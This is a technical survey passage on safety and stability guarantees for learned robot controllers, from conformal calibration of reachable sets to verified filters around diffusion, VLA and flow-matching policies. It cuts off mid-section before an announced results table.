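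Scenario optimisation, the theory behind these bounds, replaces a requirement on all states with the same requirement on random samples. Lin and Bansal show that split conformal prediction gives the same formula. If a run's score is the negative of its smallest margin, the safe fraction of S follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1, as in the earlier calculation for calibration sets. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) likewise finds that the two methods produce identical estimates of reachable sets when their parameters match.

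Neither method can recover much when the value function scores unsafe states higher than safe ones. Lin and Bansal therefore retrained the network on the margins of simulated runs, weighting errors on the cautious side only a thousandth as much as other errors. The table shows the volume they could verify at 99.99% safety.

| Task | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
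| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The repaired guarantee is weaker than the original one, partly because the exact V covers the worst disturbance, while the simulated runs contained no disturbances. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

The bound also limits the unsafe fraction of S by volume, but a robot does not visit that volume evenly. A policy that keeps steering towards a hazard spends much of its time near the edge of S, where a small error can change the sign of Ṽ. If the filter takes over in a layer that makes up 1% of S, a bound of 0.01% on the whole set still allows 1% of that layer to be unsafe.

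### Calibrating the filter and then testing it

One way to avoid the problem of uneven visits is to test the whole filtered system in the conditions of use. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use conformal prediction twice. They first measure how far the learned value exceeds the value that the learned safety policy achieves in simulation. The filter uses the threshold of these errors, q, as a safety margin and takes over when Ṽ − q at the next state is zero or less. They then freeze the filter, run it from new starting states and count failures, which gives the same Beta distribution as before.

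The second stage is necessary because subtracting q makes the filter take over earlier. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this change in behaviour can break exchangeability.

The test simulated a car overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic, a system with ten state variables. It used five value functions that differed only in their random initial weights, with q chosen for 94% coverage. The unfiltered controller collided or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. With each value function alone as the filter, the rates were 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22%.

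The network with the 22% rate also had the largest margin, 2.37, compared with 0.87 for the best network. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that its safety policy took over so early that it encountered situations that were rare in its training. A larger margin therefore does not guarantee safer behaviour when the fallback is itself a learned policy.

An ensemble of all five networks failed in 2 of 50 runs (4%), which was better than the worst network but no better than the best one. The ensemble overrides the original controller only when all five networks rate the next state as unsafe, so a single network that wrongly rates it as safe can delay the intervention. With so few runs, the Beta formula shows only that the ensemble's failure rate is below about 12%, with 95% confidence.

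### Choosing which states to simulate

Random sampling uses most of its runs on states that are obviously safe. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses states near the predicted boundary instead. After each simulated run, the method updates a statistical model of the value function and uses it to choose the next state. The corrected set can therefore take a new shape, whereas Lin and Bansal's methods can only select a level of the original function.

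States chosen this way are not exchangeable, so the usual bounds do not apply. Deglurkar and colleagues adapt the Pick-to-Learn algorithm, whose bound depends on how many of the available samples the learner needed. If a few dozen samples are enough to determine a model that also fits all the others, the model probably fits new ones too. The original algorithm always picks the sample with the largest error. In active learning, that error is unknown until the simulation is run, so the adapted version uses an upper estimate from conformal prediction instead.

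The test was a race between two simulated drones with 12 state variables, two to four of which varied at a time. The table compares the error bounds. For Lin and Bansal's second method, it includes the version that gave the lowest bound.

| Variables that vary | Active sampling | Lin and Bansal, first method | Lin and Bansal, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, common situation | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
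| 2, rare situation | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 3, common situation | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 4, common situation | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The second method usually had the tightest bound but used the most samples. Active sampling needed fewer samples than every alternative except one, which wrongly excluded more safe states. The bound for active sampling covers both safe states wrongly excluded from the set and unsafe states wrongly included in it, while the other two bounds cover only the unsafe states. These averages leave out attempts that had not finished after 70 rounds.

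The bounds for active sampling are probably too low. The proof treats a conformal guarantee that holds on average over new states as if it held for all of them at once. Without that assumption, an analyst has to add the conformal failure probability to each bound, which raises them to about 0.07 for two variables and 0.16 for four.

### When the controller receives only an estimate

V assumes that the control can depend on the true state. A robot with a camera has only an estimate, which may be wrong in the most harmful direction. Lin and colleagues handle this by fixing the controller π and treating the estimation error e as a further disturbance:

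rate of change of x = f(x, π(x + e), w)

H = min over w and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), w)

Without the maximum over controls, V now describes what this controller achieves in the worst case. For a simple controller, the minimum can be computed exactly. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use a network verifier to bound its output over all permitted errors, which makes the result conservative but still valid.

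In one application of this method, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. Over 20 seconds, the aircraft provably stays on the runway if the estimation errors remain within limits that cover 99.68% of the errors on the test images. With limits that cover 99.7%, the same controller fails, but other controller settings found through the analysis remain safe.

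If the error limits hold for 99.68% of images, they hold throughout a much smaller share of runs. If the camera took ten images per second and the errors were independent, about 47% of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the limits. Such an error would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof would no longer cover that run.

In a second test, with a rover steering around obstacles in the dark, random simulation was a poor substitute for a worst-case analysis. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random estimation errors from each grid state, but missed many states that the analysis had correctly identified as unsafe, probably because random errors tend to cancel out. In a simplified version of the task with a neural controller, NNV, a tool that propagates sets step by step, produced unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from the grid. Because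 it relies on a grid, the approach is still limited to a few state variables.

### Safety filters inside a world model

Some failures have no obvious margin function. Nobody can easily write down the distance between a tilted bag of sweets and a spill, but people can recognise a spill in a picture. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore compute the value function inside a learned world model. Its encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network predicts how an action a changes z. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, takes the place of the margin. The value function then satisfies

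V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z')] }

where z' is the predicted next latent state. E is an average over the model's predictions, so this version does not guard against the worst disturbance. The latent state in one of the experiments has 544 numbers, and Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning.

In a simulated car task whose exact solution could also be computed, the learned safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states where this was possible, compared with 246 for a policy that received the true state. In a simulated task where an arm had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of runs. On a real arm handling a bag of sweets, it cut the spills of a poorly trained diffusion policy from 11 to 4 in 15 runs, a 63.6% reduction.

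Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfect solution would give assurance only relative to the data used to build the world model and the classifier. Conformal prediction can calibrate parts of such a filter. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), for example, a user shows the robot a picture of what to avoid, and a conformal threshold determines how similar a situation must be to count as a failure. This calibration covers the similarity measure but not the learned value function, whose errors Agrawal and colleagues assume to be small.

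### Hazards that the latent state leaves out

A filter that receives only z must give the same verdict for all situations with the same z. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that compression can discard information needed to predict a hazard while keeping enough to reconstruct images well.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested safety filters on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter trained on ordinary colour images failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it succeeded every time. A classifier on the colour images was still right 87% of the time, mostly because overheating was rare in the data, so standard accuracy figures partly hid the problem.

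In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour images showed a spill once it had happened but not whether the bottle was full. The world model estimated the risk at below 20% before more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor in the gripper, the model made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

A conformal bound does not reveal such a gap. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a randomly placed block. The images show the block, but the world model's training does not require the encoder to keep information about it. They compared filters that used the world model's own encoder, a version also trained to predict safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold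 so that the filter should accept at most 2% of hazardous actions.

| Encoder | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Trained jointly | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error. The first did so by rejecting many actions near walls, which made up for the block hazards it could not detect. In a set of 600 scene pairs, only the position of the block differed within each pair, making the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. This filter gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116.

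A proof about the latent state therefore needs extra margins before it applies to the robot. Mootz and colleagues describe one margin for errors in the predicted latent motion and another for the largest drop in safety between real states that share a latent state. If one of two such states is safe and the other leads to a collision, the second margin leaves no safety for the filter to certify. Computing either margin requires the true state, which is usually unavailable outside a simulator.

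The separate encoder can recover only what the images contain, so it would not have helped with the wax. The 2% bound applies only to actions drawn the same way as the random actions in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to actions proposed by a planner.

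## Proving safety around a generative policy too large to verify

A diffusion policy or a VLA is far too large for reachability tools to bound. Engineers can still prove safety properties of a robot that uses such a model if all of the model's output passes through a small component before it reaches the motors. They assume that the large model could output anything within a known range and prove that the small component is safe in every case. The proof can cover the robot's whole motion if the component is a network that follows a stored plan, but it may cover only the next action if the component is a network that picks that action.

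### Following a plan that no longer changes

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, apply the idea to generative models that output a plan, meaning a list of target states p_1 to p_K, instead of motor commands. Their method, SaGe-MP, has four steps:

1. Sample a plan from the large model and keep it fixed.
2. Use a small network to steer the robot along the plan. At every step it receives the differences between the robot's state and the next few target states, and it outputs a command.
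3. Bound every state the robot can reach while it tracks this plan, from all permitted starts and under all permitted disturbances.
4. Keep the plan if the computed sets avoid every obstacle and the last set lies inside the goal. Otherwise discard it and sample another.

A fixed plan is a list of numbers, so verification doesn't have to include the model that produced it. The remaining loop contains the dynamics and the tracking network, which has at most 100 neurons and often just two hidden layers of eight neurons each. The network can be this small because it only corrects deviations from the plan, and the planner chooses the route.

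The robot approaching a person shows why this works. Suppose a large model plans the gap p_k for every step, and the robot drives at u_k = 10(d_k − p_{k+1}). Inserting this speed into d_{k+1} = d_k − 0.1u_k + w_k gives

d_{k+1} = p_{k+1} + w_k

With speeds limited to 1 metre per second, the gap therefore stays within 2 centimetres of the plan if the robot starts within 2 centimetres of the plan and the planned gap changes by at most 8 centimetres per step. Any such plan that stays at 0.52 metres or more is safe, however it was generated.

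For real robots the tracking error has no such simple formula, so Nath and colleagues compute it. They write all 100 steps as a single function of the starting state and the disturbances, then compute affine bounds on that function. The bounds are useful only for small networks. With a larger network of three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed sets grew without limit, although the simulated runs stayed close together.

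### A library of safe plans

A robot with one verified plan would always take the same route, which defeats the purpose of a generative planner. SaGe-MP therefore stores several verified plans. At run time, the planner samples a new plan from the robot's current state. The method then finds the stored plan with the smallest total squared distance from the new plan, and the robot tracks the stored plan instead of the new one. A bad sample can lead to a poor choice of route, but every available route is safe in the model.

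Nath and colleagues also prove how many samples the library needs to imitate the planner well. If a fraction p of the planner's samples lie close enough to the new plan, and the method can verify all of them, then

C ≥ ln(1/α)/p

draws are enough for the library to contain one of them with probability at least 1 − α. For p = 0.05 and α = 0.05, that is 60 draws. This theorem assumes motion without disturbances and concerns only how closely the robot follows the planner's intentions. In a test where the planner sometimes flew above an obstacle and sometimes below it, two stored plans already reproduced both routes.

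The drawback is that new images cannot change a plan while the robot is following it. Each plan lasts 5 seconds for the quadcopters in the tests and 10 seconds for the simulated wheeled robot. But the reachable sets do not depend on the obstacles, so when the obstacles move, a computer can compare the stored sets with the new layout. This took 0.12 seconds in one test.

### What certification added

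Nath and colleagues measured how often uncertified plans were safe. The diffusion and flow-matching planners steered a quadcopter with six state variables past a round obstacle. The vision-language model, which had no training for the task, planned routes for a wheeled robot.

| Planner | Plans sampled | Safe when executed without feedback | Safe with the tracking network | Safe after certification |
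|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Flow matching | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100% |
| Vision-language model | 50 | – | 16% | 100% |

The tracking network alone removed about three quarters of the diffusion planner's failures. Certification removed the rest by discarding every plan it could not prove safe. The 100% figure therefore applies to the stored plans and their permitted starts, and the planner itself did not improve. For the vision-language model, at least five of every six samples were wasted.

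Another test compared certification with simulation. In a million random simulations of a quadcopter tracking a plan past an obstacle, seven ended in a collision. SaGe-MP rejects this plan after one computation because the computed reachable set overlaps the obstacle. The overlap alone would give a verdict of "unknown", but the seven collisions prove the plan unsafe. A statistical method would probably have accepted the plan, because seven failures in a million runs put the failure rate below about 1.3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

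A learned barrier function did much worse. This is a network trained to distinguish states from which the robot can stay safe from those where it cannot. A filter that used it to override the controller kept only 46.4% of 1,000 runs of a wheeled robot safe. Training had enforced the barrier conditions at sampled states but did not guarantee them at the states in between.

Computing the sets took about 2 minutes per plan for the six-variable quadcopter and about 36 minutes for one with 12 state variables. Processing a library of five plans for the 12-variable quadcopter one at a time would take about three hours. The result covers starting positions within 10 centimetres in each direction and assumes the initial speed and tilt are known exactly.

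The proof also assumes that the engineers know the dynamics, a limit on the disturbance and the position of every obstacle, and that the tracking network receives the true state. Nath and colleagues sometimes replaced the equations of motion with a learned model, in which case the disturbance range must also cover the model's error. For the quadcopter, they used a disturbance range 25 times narrower with the learned model than with the exact equations, so the proof for the learned model provides little evidence that a real quadcopter would be safe.

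A vision-language model planned a real wheeled robot's route from a photograph and a written instruction. One instruction was to drive over a burger and avoid all other food. The robot stayed inside the computed sets, but the proof assumes a specification that already defines whether a burger counts as an obstacle.

### A small network that picks the final action

A robot that has to react to new images needs its large model at every step. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, keep it in the loop and divide the policy in two. In their system, FEARL, a large model processes the camera image and the instruction, and summarises them in a context vector z of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A safety module with two layers of 32 neurons receives z together with the readings s of a few simple sensors, and it picks the action. The requirement on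 this module has the form

if s lies in the region R, the action is not in the set U(R), for every possible z

In the indoor task, s contains the distances along 11 lidar rays that cover the half-circle in front of the robot. The robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. One of five rules is that it must not drive forward if the distances along the three middle rays are all less than 20 centimetres. A proof of this rule covers every value of z, so it holds even if the large model misreads the image or somebody manipulates the instruction.

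A verifier searches the module's inputs for regions where all the rules hold. While the robot runs, if the input falls in one of these certified regions, the action passes unchecked. Otherwise, a safety filter checks the action against the rules and replaces it if it breaks one. Corsi and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings. They ran the indoor task with two different large models, a VLA with about 256 million parameters and a custom model.

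| Task | Certified share of inputs | Success without filter | Success with filter | Violations without filter | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, VLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

With the filter, no run in any setting had a violation. The verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, once, before deployment.

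For the VLA, the filter prevented violations in 2.7% of runs but reduced the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. It replaced only about 1% of actions, or at most about six in a typical full-length run of 500 steps. One possible reason for the drop is that the filter turns the robot away from an obstacle and the VLA keeps turning it back. The VLA version had a larger certified share than the custom one, so this share is a poor guide to how much the filter will disturb the task. Corsi and colleagues point out that the disturbance also depends on which inputs the robot encounters.

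### What the sensor rules leave open

The FEARL proof links one sensor reading to one action and contains no equation for how the robot moves, so it can show that each decision follows the rules but not that the robot never collides. In the simulator, the robot moves at most 6 centimetres per quarter-second step, which makes a 20-centimetre threshold reasonable for walls. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 35 centimetres in one step, which is more than the threshold.

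The rules also have gaps. Taken literally, the rule for the middle rays applies only when all three are short, so a table leg that blocks just one ray does not trigger it. When obstacles are close on both the left and the right, the rules together forbid all three actions, and the robot has no stop action.

Even within the certified regions, the verifier allows a small error. It relies partly on sampling, and its result is that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues turn this into a bound on violations by the filtered robot:

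violation rate ≤ 0.005 × D × certified share

D is how many times denser the robot's visits are at their peak than they would be if spread evenly over all inputs. If the robot spends half its time in 0.25% of the input space, for instance along walls, D is at least 200. The bound for the VLA is then at least 0.91, which is too weak to be useful.

The five threshold rules in this case take almost no time to check, so the filter could check every action, including those in the certified regions, and the 0.5% would no longer matter. For rules this simple, verification mainly helps engineers learn before deployment where the filter might intervene. Skipping the check saves time only when the constraints are slow to evaluate.

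Corsi and colleagues also tested a version of the system on a real robot in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the filter, the robot had no collisions in 18 runs and reached its goal in 11 of them (61.1%). Without the filter, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8%). If the filter had made no difference, there would have been only about a 2% chance of all five collisions falling in the unfiltered runs, so the filter probably helped.

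The filtered robot's safety remains uncertain. At 95% confidence, the runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 15%, because a robot with that rate would still complete all 18 without a collision about 5% of the time (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05). The proof cannot remove this uncertainty because it assumes that the lidar readings are right. On the real robot, the software replaces a missing reading with 3 metres, the value for free space, so a shiny surface that returns no signal looks like an open path. The software also averages the last three to five scans, at about ten scans per second, which delays its response to moving objects.

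### Correcting plans with barrier functions

Another option is to let the large model produce its plan or action and correct it with a control barrier function. This is a function h that is positive or zero in safe states, together with the condition

rate of change of h ≥ −a·h

with a > 0. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. In the approach example without disturbances, h is d − 0.5 and the condition becomes u ≤ a(d − 0.5). With a = 1 per second, a policy that proposes 1 metre per second at a gap of 1 metre gets half of that. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the proposed one, usually by solving a small optimisation problem.

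The designer has to supply an h for which some permitted command satisfies the condition in every safe state. For the version of the robot that needs time to brake, h = d − 0.5 is invalid because it ignores the stopping distance.

SafeDiffuser, an early method of this kind, applies the condition while a diffusion model is still denoising its plan, correcting every point in every round. This can leave some points stuck at the edge of an obstacle while their neighbours move on, so the plan contains a jump that no robot can follow. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) reports such jumps in 69–100% of SafeDiffuser's plans for a maze, depending on the variant. Its own method generates a complete plan before correcting it, and produced no jumps in 100 trials.

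The theorem for SafeFlowMatcher guarantees that every point of the finished plan lies in the safe set. The proof assumes that the filter can push each point in any direction, and it does not include the robot's dynamics. In *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, the same group (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) later tested what happens when a robot executes such plans, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a limit on its torso height. SafeFM in the table is a flow-matching version of SafeDiffuser.

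| Method | Plan respects the limit | Runs that break the limit | Computing time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | yes | 85% | 1,012 ms |
| SafeFM | yes | 60% | 818 ms |
| SafeFlowMatcher | yes | 99% | 830 ms |
| SafeStreamingFlow | yes | 0% | 7 ms |

The paper's text gives a lower range of 46–85% for the older methods, but even in that range, a safe plan was no evidence of a safe run. SafeStreamingFlow, the group's new method, generates one state at a time and applies the filter to the command the robot is about to execute. It kept 90% of the unfiltered planner's score.

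The safety guarantee depends on the filter finding a permitted command at every step, and Jang and colleagues do not prove that it always will. In the largest maze, the filter sometimes found none, and a few runs entered the forbidden area. In a car-racing simulation where the planner ran without feedback, the filter reduced the share of runs with violations on one track from 97% to 20%.

Filters for VLAs also need to know where the obstacles are. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to identify the most dangerous object in the scene, locates it with a depth camera and encloses it in an ellipsoid. A barrier function then keeps the robot's hand out of the ellipsoid. In simulation, this improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%. The theorem covers only the hand and one obstacle, not the rest of the arm, and it assumes that the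 ellipsoid contains the whole object. But to remove noise, the software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre. If some of those points belong to the object, as points on a pan's handle might, the ellipsoid may not contain all of it.

Some constraints have no convenient formula for h, but a collision checker can still test whether a given arm position is allowed. *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds a safeguard from these yes-or-no results. The safeguard starts from a permitted position and shortens each flow-matching update until the result passes the check, both in training and in use. With it, every step was safe, compared with 78% without it, and the policy completed 11 of 30 tasks instead of 13. The difference in completed tasks could easily be chance with so few runs. Generating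 a batch of actions took 1.35 seconds instead of 0.07. The checker also used exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate.

### Actions checked against a written specification

A large model can also write the constraints instead of proposing the action. In *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model takes an instruction and measurements of the scene and describes all valid actions in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The description covers the goal, the relevant physics and the robot's limits. An ordinary search program then looks for an action that fits the description, and a verifier checks that action before the robot moves.

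The description represents uncertain quantities as intervals, and the check must pass for every value in them. Suppose a gripper squeezes a cup from two sides with force N. The cup does not slip if 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the acceleration of gravity. If the mass is between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms and the friction coefficient is 0.5, N must be at least about 3.9 newtons to hold the heaviest cup. If the friction coefficient could be as low as 0.4, the minimum rises to about 4.9 newtons. The verifier evaluates such conditions with exact interval arithmetic, and the check can be proved correct in Lean.

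Fan and colleagues list what a certificate does not cover:

- whether the intervals contain the true values
- whether the robot carries out its commands accurately enough
- whether the conditions hold between the checked points of a motion
- whether real contact follows the stated physics

On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 two-armed tasks, LEAP executed only plans that Lean had certified and completed 73.8% of the tasks, more than any other system on the leaderboard. The failures include cases in which it found no plan to certify. On the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, it succeeded in 61.5% of cases with a single attempt and in 95% when it could look again and replan once. Most failed first attempts were therefore recoverable, but passing the check had not ensured success. LEAP completed 13 of 15 runs on a real arm, while a language model that controlled the arm directly completed 5.

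These figures measure task success, and Fan and colleagues report no collision rates. Safety depends mainly on who writes the specification. In SaGe-MP and FEARL, engineers write the safety requirement and the large model cannot change it. In LEAP, a language model writes the constraints for each task, and the verifier cannot detect a missing one. If the model omits the constraint to avoid a person's hand reaching across the table, Lean will certify a motion that passes through the hand.

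### Hazards that range sensors cannot express

Corsi and colleagues note that FEARL cannot handle the hazard of a robot putting a glass cup down near the edge of a table. The lidar measures distances and cannot distinguish glass from steel or a cup from a book. The camera image contains this information, but it reaches the safety module only through the context vector z, and each proved rule has to hold for every z. This requirement protects the robot from the large model's errors, but it also prevents any rule from depending on what that model has recognised.

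Roboticists call a hazard semantic when it depends on what objects are and how people use them. Collision avoidance does not prevent such hazards. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of an arm that carries a cup of water over a laptop. The arm hits nothing, but a spill would ruin the laptop. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, add that a physical filter cannot detect the danger in handing over a knife, while a language model that can detect it is too slow to prevent a collision. They recommend separate safeguards for the two problems, both outside the large model.

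A single semantic rule is often easy to write down once somebody has thought of it. If the robot knows the positions of the cup and the table edge, "keep the cup at least 10 centimetres from the edge" is an ordinary geometric constraint that a barrier function or a reachability proof can handle. Covering every such rule is much harder. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, mention blankets on heaters, uncut blueberries for a one-year-old, and bleach mixed with ammonia. They consider a complete list of rules infeasible, and a state space that describes both the physics and the meaning of a scene extremely hard to define. The harm may also come long after the action, when the child eats the blueberry, so a proof over five seconds of motion would miss it. Even with a long list of rules, the robot has to determine which ones apply to the current scene,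 which *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) identifies as a key challenge.

Most current attempts use a large model to recognise the hazard and a conventional filter to enforce the resulting constraint. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one such attempt, by Brunke and colleagues, that uses barrier functions for semantic constraints. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a safety value function whose input includes constraints in words, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". Its tests involve collisions and block-stacking order, which are still very different from the blueberry example.

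Latent safety filters, like the one Nakamura and colleagues tested on a bag of sweets, depend on a world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that in unfamiliar situations this model can predict futures that would never happen.

In all these designs, the guarantee covers only hazards that the system has recognised. If the recogniser misses the cup in 3% of scenes, the filter has no constraint to enforce in those scenes, even if it provably enforces every constraint it is given. Calibration runs can bound the miss rate, but only for hazards that someone has anticipated and labelled.

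## Stability guarantees for diffusion and flow-matching policies

Stability guarantees concern whether a robot ends up where it should, which a safety proof does not establish. A target state x* is asymptotically stable if a robot that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. It is globally asymptotically stable if the robot also converges to it from every starting state.

### What a Lyapunov function proves

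The Lyapunov function V in a stability proof has to meet three conditions:

- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V falls along every trajectory, so ∇V · dx/dt < 0 everywhere except at x*.

For a global result, V must also grow without limit far from the target.

In the example of the robot approaching a person, the target is a gap of 1 metre. Without disturbances and in continuous time, V = (d − 1)² meets all the conditions:

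rate of change of d = −0.5(d − 1)

rate of change of V = 2(d − 1) × (−0.5)(d − 1) = −(d − 1)²

With disturbances of up to 2 centimetres per step, V is certain to decrease only when the robot is outside the range from 0.6 to 1.4 metres, so the proof no longer shows that the robot settles at 1 metre.

A robot can be unsafe even while V decreases. For example, if a person stands directly between the robot and its target, a policy that drives straight toward the target keeps lowering V even as the robot hits the person.

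A Lyapunov function V can still prove safety from some starting states, because V never rises above its starting value. If the gap starts at 1.5 metres, V starts at 0.25, so the gap stays between 0.5 and 1.5 metres and never falls below the half-metre limit. If the gap starts at 2.4 metres, V starts at 1.96, which is too high to rule out a collision. Without disturbances, this robot would still stay at least 1 metre away, but V alone does not prove it.

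### Sampling and motion

In a generative policy, two different processes can converge: the sampling that turns noise into an action, and the motion of the robot that carries the action out. For flow matching, with h for the action under construction and a velocity as the action, the two processes are

dh/ds = u(h, s; x), from noise at s = 0 to the finished action at s = 1

dx/dt = h(1)

In a flow-matching policy, the sampling time s runs from 0 to 1 within a single control step, while the state x stays fixed. The physical time t runs for the whole task. A diffusion policy has the same two time scales, with denoising steps in place of s.

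A proof about u can show that samples settle on the demonstrated actions, but not that these actions take the robot to its target. Suppose that in every demonstration the robot drives towards the person at 0.5 metres per second and the recording ends at the target gap of 1 metre. A stable sampler may then produce 0.5 metres per second at every gap. In that case, a robot starting 2 metres away drives past the target and reaches the half-metre limit after three seconds.

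Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Guidance*, apply a Lyapunov condition to the sampling process. Their method, LyaGuide, steers a pretrained flow model towards samples with a low V, such as plans with a high predicted reward. If an existing guidance method adds a term c to the sampling velocity u, LyaGuide requires

∇V · (u + c) ≤ −δV

where δ > 0 sets how fast V must fall. Wherever c breaks this condition, LyaGuide replaces it with

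c − [∇V · (u + c) + δV] ∇V / ‖∇V‖²

For example, let the sample be a speed h, with V = (h − 0.2)² and δ = 1. At h = 0.6, V is 0.16 and its gradient is 0.8. If u + c would raise h at a rate of 0.1, the correction subtracts 0.3, so h falls at a rate of 0.2, which just meets the condition.

In planning tests with simulated walking and running robots, Zhang and colleagues combined two flow models with five guidance methods. LyaGuide raised the average score in nine of the ten combinations and left the other unchanged. The best average rose from 71.0 to 76.2. But V is a function of the sampled plan here, so a falling V means that the plan's predicted reward is improving, not that a robot is approaching a target. Even for sampling, the guarantee only concerns convergence over unlimited time, while real samplers stop after a fixed time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction does not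 generally preserve the intended distribution.

A policy can still fail when its sampler converges almost perfectly. Nazerian, Zhao and Pezeshki (2026), in *Manifold-Stable Flow Matching*, prove that their samples converge to a set of valid actions by the end of sampling. In their test on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, this set consisted of flat patches fitted to demonstrated sequences of eight pusher positions. The samples ended about four orders of magnitude closer to the set than those of an ordinary flow-matching policy, but with repeated disturbances to the block, success rose only from 74% to 82%. The theorem places no condition on the block's position.

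### Velocities that always approach the target

*Let the Dynamics Flow* (Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues, 2026) develops stable flow matching dynamical systems (SFMDS), which apply the Lyapunov condition to the robot's motion. The method is for policies that sample a velocity given either the current position or the position and orientation of the robot's hand.

Using the squared distance to the target as V would forbid any movement away from the target, such as the loop in a handwritten letter. SFMDS therefore learns a second network ψ that maps each state x to a point y = ψ(x) in another space. In this latent space, the demonstrated paths should lead steadily inwards even if they curve away from the target in the real one. The Lyapunov function is the squared latent distance

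V(x) = ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x*)‖²

and the policy may only produce velocities for which

(y − y*) · dy/dt < 0

where y* is the latent target. In each state, this condition permits half of all directions. Several earlier methods pushed the latent velocity towards the direction of steepest descent, which leaves little room for alternatives. With half of all directions available, the policy can learn to pass an object on either side.

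SFMDS enforces the condition during sampling by steering the partially generated velocity h into the permitted half-space by s = 1. Stable sampling helps the robot converge here because the robot's own Lyapunov function defines that half-space.

The method has two variants. The hard variant builds the correction into the policy, requires an invertible ψ, and comes with a theorem that the target is globally asymptotically stable. The soft variant penalizes forbidden velocities during training. It has no comparable proof because the penalty can be evaluated only at sampled states in a bounded region.

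The theorem applies to continuous time, but a robot that moves in steps can overshoot. With steps of 0.1 seconds in the approach example, any forward speed below 10 metres per second brings the robot closer to the target when the gap is 1.5 metres, but only speeds below 0.2 metres per second do when the gap is 1.01 metres. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues therefore shrink the permitted set from half of the space to a ball that excludes such overshoots. Rare failures remain possible if ψ changes very sharply between neighbouring states.

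The experiments compared both variants with the same kind of flow-matching policy without stability conditions, using three datasets. The first contains 30 two-dimensional handwriting motions, the second contains 10 motions with several intersecting routes each, and the third contains simulated pouring motions with full hand positions and orientations. The table shows the share of runs that missed the goal and the number of commands per second on a fast graphics card.

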